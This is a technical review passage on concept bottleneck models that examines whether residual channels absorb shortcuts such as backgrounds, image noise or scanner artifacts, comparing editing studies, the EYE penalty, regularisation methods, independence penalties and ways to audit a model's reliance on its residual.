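The strongest hint of a harmful residual comes from one scenario in which models trained on keyboards photographed with dogs had to recognise keyboards photographed with cats. The bottleneck alone scored 0.62, and adding the residual lowered this to 0.40. Fine-tuning raised both models to 0.94, so the embedding contained enough information to recognise the keyboards. The residual had learned something from the training photographs that did not carry over to the photographs with cats.

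That something may have been the dog, or it may have been accidental detail, since the residual was trained on at most about 100 photographs per class. In another scenario, where tables appeared with books in training and with cats in the test, the residual raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.76. Over all ten scenarios, the residual made almost no difference to accuracy before editing.

The editing experiments measured accuracy. Because r is linear, a more direct test could have compared r's weights for "keyboard" with the concept vector for "dog", or removed the dog direction from the embedding before applying r.

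### Edits by thirty users

The edits above require someone to know which concept is spurious. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore asked 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers to edit models without that knowledge. In each of nine MetaShift scenarios, every volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, and was asked to remove those that might stop the model from working in the real world. The volunteers saw no accuracy figures until they had finished.

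This study used different models, which took their embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and their concepts from text descriptions instead of labelled images. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose the descriptions by looking up each class in ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

On average, a volunteer deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. Each of the 30 volunteers improved the models on average, and eight improved them in every scenario. The table compares their edits with random deletions from the same ten concepts and with a greedy procedure. The greedy procedure repeatedly deleted the concept whose removal helped most on test photographs, until it had deleted as many concepts as the volunteer.

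| Model | Accuracy before editing | Random deletion | Users' deletion | Greedy deletion | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck alone | 0.620 | −0.016 | +0.099 | +0.120 | +0.204 |
| Bottleneck with residual | 0.642 | −0.020 | +0.094 | +0.124 | +0.224 |

The residual made little difference to the gains. Users' edits helped the model with a residual more than the model without one in five of the nine scenarios, and greedy deletion also helped it slightly more on average. The largest improvement was for keyboards that had always appeared with cats in training. Accuracy rose from 0.520 in both models to 0.788 with the residual and 0.787 without it. With the residual, accuracy over all five classes also rose, from 0.764 to 0.811, so the improvement for keyboards did not come mainly at the expense of other classes.

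These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a residual generally preserves a deleted shortcut. The amount of information left over may depend on the concept bank. The bank drawn from text may have covered more of what the embedding contained about the companion object, leaving less for the residual to fit. The users also deleted several concepts, while the earlier experiment deleted one, so they may have removed related concepts that carried the same information.

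Rescaling offers a simpler explanation. The description of the user study mentions deletion but not rescaling, and in the earlier experiment deletion alone helped both models about equally. The two experiments used different embeddings, concept banks, scenarios and edits, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered. Together they show that a residual sometimes weakens an edit, but not that leftover shortcuts are the reason.

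### An attempt to reproduce the edits

*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) repeated the original post-hoc CBM experiments. It generally reproduced the claims that post-hoc CBMs keep the accuracy of the original network and do not need labelled concept datasets, but could not reproduce the claim about editing.

In the MetaShift experiment, the bottleneck alone scored 0.8637 before editing, 0.8639 after pruning, and 0.8638 after pruning and rescaling. In the user study, users' deletions lowered accuracy from 0.822 to 0.733, and random deletion lowered it to 0.741. Even greedy deletion, which is designed to find the most helpful deletions, lowered it to 0.747. Poor choices by the users therefore cannot explain the failure.

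The two teams may not have measured the same thing. The unedited model's accuracy on MetaShift was about 0.21 higher in the reproduction than in the original, so the reproduction may have used a milder shift or measured accuracy over all five classes. Midavaine and colleagues also reported that the original work lacked some details and code.

Their editing figures are for bottlenecks without a residual, so they do not directly test the leftover explanation. But that explanation relies on the finding that edits work well without a residual. If edits do not work reliably without one, a smaller gain from editing a model with a residual is weak evidence of what the residual contains.

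### Backgrounds in dash-camera images

Sinha and Zhang (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that, in a dash-camera experiment by Sawada and Nakamura, background features dominated the concepts a model had learned for itself, while the model ignored more important features such as red lights.

The original paper, *C-SENN* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022), supports a narrower conclusion. Sawada and Nakamura trained models to choose among four driving actions: going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The training data came from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dash-camera images with 21 human-labelled concepts, such as "green light". The models received only the driving actions as labels, so they had to form 21 concepts of their own.

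Sawada and Nakamura inspected the concepts with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a unit in the network. They judged the concepts of their earlier model hard to interpret in street scenes. A new training method made the concepts respond to smaller regions, and one concept responded to traffic signals. The maps are consistent with the survey's account, but Sawada and Nakamura do not state that background dominated the earlier model or that the model ignored red lights.

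The new method discouraged reliance on scenery. It used an object detector to find cars, signals and other objects in each image, then replaced everything outside those regions with noise. It trained the model to compute similar concepts from the original and the altered image. This and a loss that grouped images requiring the same action raised the average F1 score, which combines missed actions and false alarms, from 0.539 to 0.618. A CBM trained on the human-labelled concepts scored 0.610.

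Some units in the new model still responded to the whole image when the road was clear. Sawada and Nakamura compare this to a human driver taking in the entire view. It would be a shortcut if the units measured the colour of the sky, but not if they measured whether the road was empty, which is a good reason to drive forward.

The concepts in these models were not named in advance, so the models had no separate residual channel. The case shows that concepts learned only from the label can be hard to interpret, and residual units are usually learned from the label too. It does not show what a residual channel learns when named concepts already cover the traffic lights.

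### What inspection of unnamed units has shown

In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura combined 21 named concepts with nine unnamed units on the same driving task. The model's average F1 score for the driving actions was 0.658, compared with 0.610 for a CBM with named concepts only. Most of the improvement was on turns, with F1 rising from 0.431 to 0.525 for right turns and from 0.483 to 0.551 for left turns.

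Saliency maps for the unnamed units showed mixtures of recognisable things. One unit, for example, responded to a traffic sign, signals and the cars ahead. These are all relevant to driving, so this inspection found unknown or duplicated concepts but no obvious shortcut. Because a residual unit can respond to several things at once, a single name may not fit it.

The inspection covered only a few example images, and saliency maps cannot establish what a unit measures. The choice of network may also have helped, because the units received their input from a frozen object detector already trained to find objects in road scenes, which probably made cars and signals easier to use than scenery. When Sawada and Nakamura replaced the detector with a general image classifier, the average F1 score fell to 0.485, and even the saliency maps for named concepts no longer matched the concepts' meanings.

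Shortcuts are more plausible in Sawada and Nakamura's bird experiments. They removed some of the 112 named concepts and replaced them with the same number of unnamed units. Species accuracy changed only slightly, but agreement with the human labels fell about as much as in an ordinary CBM without those concepts, so the units had not recovered them. The units therefore predicted the species in another way. They may have used unlisted features of the birds, the backgrounds, or both, but Sawada and Nakamura did not test the model on changed backgrounds.

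The same ambiguity affects more recent work. Marcou and colleagues describe an unconstrained residual as an "inscrutable, leak-prone prediction pathway", but they tested their own design on ordinary photographs of birds and animals. With only nine concepts available, their residual greatly improved the recognition of 50 animal classes. Both the animals' habitats and features not covered by the nine concepts could have contributed, and a test on photographs with the usual habitats cannot separate the two.

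*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measured the variance of each unit in a side channel. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the channel had only one unit, and its variance was 0.0. The unit returned the same value for every image, so it could not carry a shortcut or any other information about the face.

On images of clothing, the unit for trousers varied little, because the named concepts were enough to identify them. The units for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots varied much more, because the concepts alone could not identify those classes. Variance can therefore show that a channel is unused or which classes require it, but not whether an active unit responds to a sleeve or to an accidental feature of the photograph.

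*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) treats a mixture of relevant features and shortcuts as the normal case. Researchers can use features extracted from a trained network in place of unknown concepts, but some of those features may represent the colour of the background. According to the paper, it is infeasible to separate the relevant features from the shortcuts before they enter the model.

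Backgrounds can also affect the named part of a CBM. Sinha and Zhang describe work by Margeloiu and colleagues in which saliency maps for named concepts covered irrelevant parts of the image. Some CBMs discover their concepts automatically and then attach a description to each. These models can learn entirely spurious concepts, but *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) points out that such a shortcut at least becomes explicit, so a user can find and remove it. An unnamed residual unit has no description for the user to check.

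### Watermarks, rulers and scanner traces

The evidence for watermarks and medical artifacts comes from models without a concept bottleneck or a residual channel. Wang and colleagues' experiments with image noise and patient sex as shortcuts, discussed in the next section, come closest to an exception. Ordinary classifiers can still show which artifacts a trained network encodes, and so which ones a residual fitted to its embedding might use.

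*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists photographer tags and hospital identifiers among the features that image classifiers have relied on. A hospital identifier can be a code that the scanner software stamps in the corner of every X-ray. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the internal components that detect such a code, but it studies an ordinary vision transformer rather than a concept bottleneck model.

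*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) traced skin-image artifacts to individual neurons in a classifier that separates melanoma from other skin conditions. The paper found one neuron for the scale bar that shows a lesion's size, another for blue plasters and a third for red skin. The classifier relied strongly on plasters and red skin when it predicted "other", and somewhat more on the scale bar when it predicted melanoma. It had also learned valid signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil.

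If the embedding encoded scale bars or plasters, the residual in PCBM-h could have used them to improve its skin-lesion predictions. No one has reported how much of PCBM-h's gain came from artifacts and how much from medical signs missing from the concept list.

In chest X-rays, medical devices are often a sign that a doctor has already suspected or treated a disease. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested a model that handles images and text on separating normal from abnormal X-rays. One of the concepts the model used most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Heatmaps from Jabbour and colleagues similarly showed a heart-failure model focusing on pacemakers.

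Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied the setting closest to a linear residual in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained 17 linear classifiers, called probes, on successive layers of a frozen image network to predict diseases such as pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, so a drain in the image can reveal the diagnosis. Patterns consistent with the use of drains appeared in later layers, and patterns consistent with scanner noise appeared in earlier ones.

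The residual in PCBM-h differs from the final probe mainly in that it is trained alongside fixed concept scores, which may already explain part of the label. If those concepts do not include a drain, much the same information is available to the residual as to the probe, and training would similarly favor using it. Drains are therefore a plausible shortcut for such a residual, although Pedersen and colleagues did not test this kind of residual.

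Finding an artifact in an embedding does not prove that a model uses it. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), a probe for a single concept can produce false alarms when that concept merely correlates with the label or with another concept. The paper's method considers all the listed concepts together and divides the variation in each layer into a share explained by each concept, a share explained by the label and an unexplained share. In one comparison, the more accurate of two models depended mainly on the scanner setting. The method can identify such a shortcut only if an auditor has listed it, and an unlisted artifact would remain in the unexplained share.

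## Can a penalty keep shortcuts out of the residual?

A penalty can remove a shortcut that only duplicates the named concepts. It protects much less against a shortcut that carries label information that the concepts lack, because such a shortcut looks the same as an unknown concept in the training data. Researchers have tried two kinds of penalty, one on the label predictor's use of unnamed features and the other on statistical dependence between those features and the concepts.

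### The EYE penalty

Wang and colleagues' concept credible models have two versions. The two-stage version can pick up a shortcut that correlates with an unknown concept. The other fits the concept and residual parts together under a penalty called EYE ("expert yielded estimates"). Wang, Oh and colleagues designed EYE in *Learning Credible Models* (2017) for linear models of patient risk, so that a model choosing among correlated features would choose the ones doctors already recognise.

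The concept credible version makes its prediction from two lists of numbers:

ŷ = θx · fx(x) + θc · fc(x)

Here fc(x) holds the concept scores and fx(x) is the last layer of a standard network, which may contain unknown concepts and shortcuts alike. The weights on the two lists are θc and θx. Training minimises the prediction error plus λJ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and

J = ‖θx‖₁ + √(‖θx‖₁² + ‖θc‖₂²)

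The norm ‖θx‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights on unnamed features. Penalising it tends to set many of these weights to exactly zero, so the model keeps few unnamed features. The norm ‖θc‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared concept weights. Squaring spreads weight over correlated concepts instead of putting it all on one. J equals ‖θc‖₂ if the model uses only concepts and 2‖θx‖₁ if it uses only unnamed features.

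Suppose a concept C and a shortcut S have identical values in training, and the model needs a total weight of 1 on them. The penalty J is 1 if all the weight is on C, about 1.21 if it is split equally, and 2 if it is all on S. The prediction error is the same in each case, so the total loss is lowest when all the weight is on C.

A plain sum of the two parts would be less reliable. Wang, Oh and colleagues considered a penalty, one version of which is θc²/2 + |θx|. Each unit of weight added to the concept raises this penalty more than the last, and once the concept's weight reaches 1, adding weight to the shortcut raises it less. A model that needed a total weight of 3 would therefore put 1 on C and 2 on S. With EYE, doubling every weight doubles the penalty, so the choice of C does not depend on how large the weights are.

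EYE also removes the shortcut from the linear example in which the two-stage model gave it a weight of −0.25. In that example, S was a copy of C, and the unknown concept U correlated with both. Among the weights that fit the training data perfectly, EYE selects 1 for C, 1 for U and 0 for S. Wang and colleagues prove the general result for linear models with standardised inputs in which S, but not U, correlates perfectly with C. Unlike their proof for the two-stage model, this one does not require U and S to be independent.

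### How the strength is chosen

Wang and colleagues pick the largest λ at which accuracy on biased validation data is not statistically worse than a standard network's. They judge this with 95% confidence intervals from resampled data. For the bird experiment described below, they tried values from 0.01 down to 0.000001. Values up to 0.0001 preserved accuracy on biased images, and within that range a stronger penalty gave higher accuracy on clean images.

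This rule requires no clean data and no knowledge of the shortcut. But if removing the shortcut lowers accuracy on biased data, the rule excludes any λ large enough for the penalty to remove it.

The method therefore depends on the two assumptions from the causal analysis. The clean-concept assumption is that the shortcut S does not affect the concepts, and the redundancy assumption is that S adds nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known. The penalty can separate S from U only when redundancy holds, because a model can then drop S, but not U, without losing accuracy on biased data.

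### Noise in bird photographs

Wang and colleagues tested their models on the CUB bird images with image noise as the shortcut. The noise imitates a situation where some species are harder to photograph and so have grainier pictures. Each of the 200 species was given one of ten noise levels.

They built the data to satisfy both assumptions. They trained the concept predictor on images with the same amount of noise. They then set the noise level of each biased image according to the species predicted by a separate concept bottleneck trained on clean images, not the true species. The noise therefore revealed the species only through the concepts.

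| Model | Accuracy on biased images (%) | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7 | 55.8 | −19.9 |
| Concepts only | 71.6 | 72.8 | +1.2 |
| Concepts plus unpenalised channel | 76.0 | 69.7 | −6.3 |
| Two-stage residual | 75.6 | 76.0 | +0.4 |
| EYE | 76.0 | 75.2 | −0.8 |

The model with an unpenalised channel is the EYE model with λ set to zero, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the penalty. The penalty improved performance by 5.5 percentage points on clean images and did not reduce it on biased ones. Even without the penalty, giving the label predictor easy access to the concepts removed much but not all of the damage.

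Without a penalty, the two-stage residual did as well as EYE, since the two models' confidence intervals overlap. The linear theory predicts this, because the noise was linked to the birds' unknown features only through the concepts. Both models were more accurate on clean images than the concepts alone, so their residuals carried useful information that the concepts lacked.

This evidence comes from the models' behaviour, since Wang and colleagues did not identify the features in the residuals. They produced heatmaps of the most influential pixels, but these highlighted the bird in every model, including the standard network that lost 20 points when the noise disappeared. Noise covers the whole picture, so a heatmap has no single place to mark.

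### Tests that break the assumptions

Wang and colleagues broke the clean-concept assumption by training the concept predictor on biased images, and they varied the probability that the noise level followed the species. Both of their models still had the highest accuracy on clean images until that probability reached 1. At that point, the concept predictor's training images had the same full bias as the label predictor's. This could easily happen in practice when a team learns its concepts and labels from one set of photographs.

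They broke the redundancy assumption in two ways. In one test, they replaced randomly chosen concepts with random numbers and left the noise levels unchanged. The replaced concepts became unknown concepts, which the noise level now helped to predict. With 100 concepts replaced, a linear model given the concepts and the noise level clearly outperformed one given only the concepts. The two-stage and EYE models still beat the others on clean images until no concepts remained, when they performed like the standard network.

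In the other test, the noise level was correlated with the true species, so it carried information found in neither C nor U. Strengthening this correlation raised accuracy on biased images but not on clean ones. The two-stage model did worse than the standard network on biased images and on some of the clean tests. EYE still did better than the standard network on clean images, but a channel with no penalty did about as well as EYE until the noise matched the species completely.

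All of these results are comparisons between models, so a residual that relies on the noise less than a standard network does can still rely on it.

### Patient sex and hospital records

The chest X-ray experiment used a shortcut that breaks the redundancy assumption. The task was to detect pulmonary edema, which is excess fluid in the lungs, in 107,510 X-rays. For concepts, Wang and colleagues used the 2,048 numbers in the last layer of a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, which often accompanies edema. Nobody could read or correct these unnamed numbers, so the experiment tests the penalty but not a bottleneck that a doctor could audit.

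The shortcut was the patient's sex. Wang and colleagues removed some of the women with edema and some of the men without it, until being male had a correlation of 0.65 with the diagnosis. They then tested the models on data in which this correlation ranged from −1 to 1.

Every model did much worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. Wang and colleagues consider this inevitable, because sex helped predict edema even when the concepts were known. EYE performed best across the range. It outperformed the concepts alone most clearly when the test data resembled the training data, and the other models most clearly when the correlation reversed.

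But when they raised the training correlation to between 0.7 and 1, a model using only the concepts outperformed EYE on the test data that differed most from the training data. For a hospital that expects a strong correlation to reverse, a model with no residual would have been the safer choice.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues predicted deaths among 4,000 intensive care patients from their records. The concepts were the patient's age and 15 variables from a severity score designed by physicians. They counted every other measurement as a shortcut if its correlation with a concept exceeded a chosen threshold, and set the shortcuts to zero at test time. EYE did best when the shortcuts correlated strongly with the concepts. Otherwise it came second to a model that used only the concepts.

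The two-stage model had trouble beating the simpler models here. With the threshold at 0.8, 57% of the remaining features had a correlation of at least 0.1 with some shortcut, the condition under which the linear analysis predicts failure. However, the test favours EYE because it defines shortcuts as features that correlate with the concepts, and EYE discards exactly those features, even though some may matter medically.

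### Five penalties on data with a known shortcut

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo reach a less encouraging result in *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* They too combine known concepts with unnamed features in a linear label predictor. But they construct their data so that they know which inputs are unknown concepts and which are shortcuts, and can therefore read the weight on the shortcut directly. Nobody can do this with an ordinary residual. They analyse five penalties:

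- **L1** adds up the absolute values of the unnamed weights.
- **L2** adds up the squares of the unnamed weights.
- **EYE** is the penalty J given above.
- **Causal regularisation** adds up squared weights, each divided by the probability that the feature causes the label.
- **Causal effect regularisation** adds up squared weights, each divided by the estimated size of the feature's effect on the label.

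Hong and colleagues treat the two causal penalties as equivalent and test only causal effect regularisation. The original method, from *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023), takes a list of attributes, estimates the effect of each, then trains the classifier so that its response to each attribute matches the estimate. In their synthetic and image experiments, Hong and colleagues skip the estimation and set the effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. The method's success in these tests therefore shows that a penalty can work when someone already knows which feature is the shortcut.

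Their synthetic label depends on two known and two unknown concepts:

Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

When the shortcut was a combination of the known concepts, S = 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂, every penalty removed it from the linear model. Only causal effect regularisation did so when the shortcut included the unknown concepts, S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, or when it was the label plus random noise.

When S includes the unknown concepts, a penalty can favor the shortcut over the true solution. The true solution puts weights of 1 and 2 on the unknown concepts, so its L1 penalty is 3. But Y also equals 4C₁ + S, and this solution has an L1 penalty of only about 2.3 once S is scaled to unit variance. L1 therefore drops two real features and keeps the shortcut. EYE does the same, because its penalty is 6.9 for the shortcut solution and 8.0 for the true one. The L2 penalty is smallest when the model uses S for about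 half of what the unknown concepts contribute. These results agree with Hong and colleagues' observation that L1 put all the weight on the shortcut, while L2 divided it between the shortcut and the unknown concepts.

They also varied how strongly U and S correlated in training, using one known concept, one unknown concept and a shortcut that mixed the two. The table gives the mean squared error on test data in which S was random. The training error was practically zero in every case.

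| Correlation of U and S in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.756 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.197 | 0.000 |
| 0.06 | 0.659 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.707 | 0.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.000 | 0.598 | 1.575 | 0.000 |
| 0.24 | 0.437 | 0.000 | 1.019 | 2.799 | 0.000 |
| 0.33 | 0.332 | 0.000 | 1.318 | 4.301 | 0.000 |
| 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1.480 | 5.891 | 0.000 |

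EYE was worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.06 and above, and L2 was worse from 0.15, while L1 removed the shortcut completely up to 0.33. Hong and colleagues conclude that the penalties fail as the correlation grows, but the form of the penalty evidently matters too.

EYE probably did so badly because it also penalises the concept weights, while the L1 and L2 penalties in these tests do not. A shortcut that blends a known concept C with an unknown concept U can then reduce the total penalty by replacing weight on both. Suppose Y = 4C + U, with C and U independent and of unit variance, and let S = (C + U)/√2. The true weights give an EYE penalty of J = 5.12. The prediction 3C + √2·S is identical on the training data but gives J = 4.73, so EYE drops U and relies on the shortcut. L1 on the unnamed weights alone would keep U, for a penalty of 1 instead of 1.41. If S later becomes independent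 of C and U, the EYE model's mean squared error is 4, compared with 1 for a model that uses only C. The rule for choosing λ would not detect this problem, because both solutions fit the biased data perfectly.

### What the propositions establish

Hong and colleagues also state two theoretical results, both of which need qualification. They claim that L2 and the causal penalties never increase the weight on a shortcut, whereas L1 and EYE may. Their proof shows only that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of the unnamed weights, not each individual weight.

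If U replaces C in the earlier ridge regression example, the L2 penalty raises the weight on S from 0 to 0.225. The L2 errors in the table are consistent with this.

The other result gives conditions under which each penalty removes a shortcut of the form S = δc·C + δu·U. Hong and colleagues argue that standardising the data makes δc + δu equal 1, which would satisfy the condition for L1 and help EYE. But the sum equals 1 only if C and U are perfectly correlated or S depends on just one of them. For an equal mixture of independent C and U, it is about 1.41. Standardising the inputs, though sensible for other reasons, therefore does not guarantee that a penalty will remove the shortcut.

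### Digits, sentences and intensive care

Hong and colleagues also tested the penalties on three established datasets. For images and text, they used features from networks trained on unbiased data as the concepts, rather than attributes that a person had named.

In Colored-MNIST, the model had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the answer perfectly in training and was reversed in the test. Raising the penalty's strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the AUROC by nearly 0.9. A gain this large is possible only because a model that follows the reversed colours scores far below chance.

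Every penalty except causal effect regularisation pushed the weights on unknown concepts close to zero, while the weights on the shortcut features still varied. Hong and colleagues suggest that accuracy stayed high because the known concepts were enough for such a simple task. If so, the experiment does not show that a penalty can separate an unknown concept from a shortcut.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model had to decide whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The shortcut was negation words such as "not", which were associated with contradiction in training and with entailment in the test. Penalties stronger than 0.01 reduced reliance on negation but also harmed the predictions. The known concepts were not enough for the task, and the penalties suppressed the unknown concepts along with the shortcut.

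The regression task on the MIMIC intensive care data was to predict how long a patient would stay. Hong and colleagues treated the 12 of 19 variables whose correlation with length of stay exceeded 0.1 as known concepts, and the other seven as unknown. They generated ten artificial shortcuts from the length of stay. These shortcuts were hard to remove, as in the synthetic test where the shortcut was a noisy copy of the label.

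When Hong and colleagues replaced the linear predictor with a neural network and applied the penalties to its first layer, the penalties failed even against the shortcut that depended only on known concepts. Hong and colleagues suggest that later layers can undo the effect of a penalty on the first. The concept credible models partly avoid this problem because they apply EYE to the final weights.

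### Why the two papers disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because "a shortcut correlates with an unknown concept" can mean two things. The proof by Wang and colleagues allows U and S to correlate only because both correlate with C, so once C is known, S provides no further information about U. In the failures that Hong and colleagues report, S provides information about U that C does not contain. This violates the redundancy assumption, so the proof does not apply.

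When the redundancy assumption holds, the papers' results largely agree for linear predictors. Penalties removed the synthetic shortcut made from known concepts, and EYE worked on the bird data when the noise depended only on the concepts. When the assumption fails, both papers report damage but measure it differently. Wang and colleagues test whether their model beats other models on shifted data, while Hong and colleagues test whether the weight on the shortcut reaches zero. A model can pass one test and fail the other, as EYE did with patient sex.

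The datasets also differ in how much the concepts leave unexplained. On the bird data, the concepts alone came within about four points of the best accuracy on biased images, so there was little left for a shortcut to explain. In the synthetic data, the unknown concepts accounted for nearly a quarter of the label's variance. People add a residual because the concepts leave much unexplained, and a shortcut is most likely to improve predictions in that same situation.

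EYE penalises every unnamed weight equally, so it also cannot favour U over S. In the earlier example with a noisy reading of U, the standardised weights without a penalty are 0.23 on the reading and 0.76 on the shortcut. EYE reduces both by the same amount, so the weight on the real feature reaches zero first.

### Making the residual independent of the concepts

Another group of methods restricts what the residual may contain instead of how much weight it receives. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, wanted to stop residuals from duplicating named concepts, which can blunt a person's corrections. They compared an untreated residual with three remedies:

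- **Whitening** transforms the concepts and residual units during training so that they become uncorrelated with one another.
- **A covariance penalty** adds up the squared covariances between concepts and residual units.
- **A mutual information penalty** reduces an estimate of how much the concepts reveal about the residual. Mutual information is zero only if the two are fully independent.

For one task, Zabounidis and colleagues used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. The groups served as concepts, so even a perfect concept prediction left five possible classes. They measured accuracy normally, then with the true concepts, with concepts from another image, and with a random residual.

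| Model | Ordinary accuracy | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
| Untreated residual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Covariance penalty | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With an untreated residual, substituting another image's concepts hardly changed the accuracy, so the model must have been taking most of its information from the residual. With the mutual information penalty, wrong concepts sharply lowered accuracy and correct ones raised it to 0.83. The penalty also slightly reduced ordinary accuracy, from 0.79 to 0.76 on birds and from 0.72 to 0.67 on knee X-rays.

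Covariance was less effective because it detects only straight-line relationships. If a concept score c follows a bell curve centred on zero, the covariance between c and c² is zero, although c determines c². *scCBGM* (2026), a concept bottleneck for editing gene activity in single cells, has the same limit because it penalises the covariance between known concepts and unknown factors. Its proof covers only small changes around a given point.

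*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026), also working with single-cell data, replaces covariance with a kernel measure. The method builds one table of how similar each pair of cells' concepts are and another for their unknown factors, then penalises agreement between the two tables. This penalty also catches curved relationships.

Language models use related constraints. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) penalises the cosine similarity between known and unknown embeddings, so that the unknown part does not become a mere transformation of the known concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that known and unknown representations separated more cleanly as training compute grew. Its largest model, Steerling-8B, uses a library of more than 33,000 concepts.

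### A shortcut unrelated to the concepts

Zabounidis and colleagues tested for duplicated concepts but did not include a shortcut. We can still use their CIFAR-100 task to work out how an independence penalty would affect one. Suppose someone recoloured the backgrounds of the training images with five colours, one for each class within a group, and reused the same colours in all 20 groups. Every group would contain every colour equally often, so colour would be independent of the concepts. The penalty would therefore not keep colour out of the residual, even though group and colour together would identify the class exactly.

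A residual that encoded only the colour would have zero mutual information with the concepts, so it would satisfy the penalty. It would also give perfect training accuracy whenever the concepts were correct. If the colours were random at test time, accuracy with the true concepts would drop to one in five. Making the residual independent of the concepts therefore does not exclude this shortcut, even with a better estimate of independence.

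Independence does prevent the residual from copying the concepts. In TravelingBirds, concepts complete enough to identify the species would also determine its scene, so an independent residual could not encode the scene. EYE and two-stage fitting can already handle this kind of shortcut. If a shortcut only partly overlaps with the concepts, the residual can still encode the rest.

Requiring the residual to be independent of the concepts might even favour some shortcuts over real features. If a narrowed windpipe shares information with over-inflated lungs, the network would have to remove that information before the residual could carry the rest. The residual could carry a hospital's stamp unchanged if the stamp has no relation to the lungs. Whether this makes real networks more likely to learn the stamp is an open question.

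A recent proposal for what a good residual should contain has the same blind spot. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign and even necessary when concepts are incomplete. One of the two conditions for benign leakage is sufficiency:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Once the concepts are known, the residual R should provide as much information about the label as the whole input X does. On biased training data, that includes any information in the background, so the coloured backgrounds would help a residual meet this condition. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a general problem of deep networks and leaves them out of the argument.

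The other condition, localisation, requires the information about each named concept to be in the part of the model that a correction changes. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. They construct cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet replacing a wrong concept with the right one increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen because the residual stays fixed during the correction, and the label predictor may have learned to combine it with the mistaken concept. Verghese and colleagues reduced such harm by penalising any correction that increased the training loss. Like independence, this penalty does not distinguish an unknown concept from a shortcut.

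Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own method. It can rule out shortcuts that are redundant given the concepts, but some shortcuts contain information that the concepts don't. For those, they recommend that domain experts examine what the residual has learned.

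## How can reliance on the residual be measured?

The simplest audit is to switch the residual off and count how many predicted labels change. Most published methods refine this test or measure how much of the model's accuracy the concepts can reproduce. They estimate how much a model depends on unnamed information, but a shortcut and a legitimate unknown concept can produce the same score. A model can also pass the test when a shortcut affects its predictions through the named concepts.

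### Switching the residual off

Measuring PCBM-h's reliance on its residual requires no retraining. An auditor removes the residual's contribution to the label score, recomputes every label, and compares the new labels with the originals.

Comparing only the two accuracies can hide a shortcut. In an invented example, a model sorts 1,000 bird images into waterbirds and landbirds, and 50 of the images show waterbirds on land.

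| Group | Images | Correct with residual | Correct without residual | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| All other images | 950 | 874 | 836 | 38 |
| Total | 1,000 | 884 | 876 | 68 |

Switching the residual off lowers overall accuracy only from 88.4% to 87.6%, which understates how much the model relies on it. The residual changes 68 predicted labels. It corrects 38 in the larger group but introduces errors on 30 of the 50 waterbirds on land, lowering accuracy in that group from 80% to 20%.

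The list of changed labels is useful even if nobody has annotated the backgrounds. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of all the images but 44% of the 68 whose labels changed, so someone looking through those 68 would probably notice them.

Other designs have no separate term to delete. If one network takes the concepts and the unnamed values as input together, the auditor has to replace the unnamed values with something else, such as zeros, their average, or the values from another image. This choice affects the result. A residual that adds the same constant to the "waterbird" score for every image carries no information about any of them, yet replacing it with zero can change labels, while replacing it with its average would change none. But the average value may never have occurred in training, and a network's response to an unfamiliar input is hard to interpret.

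### When the residual in PCBM-h overrides the concepts

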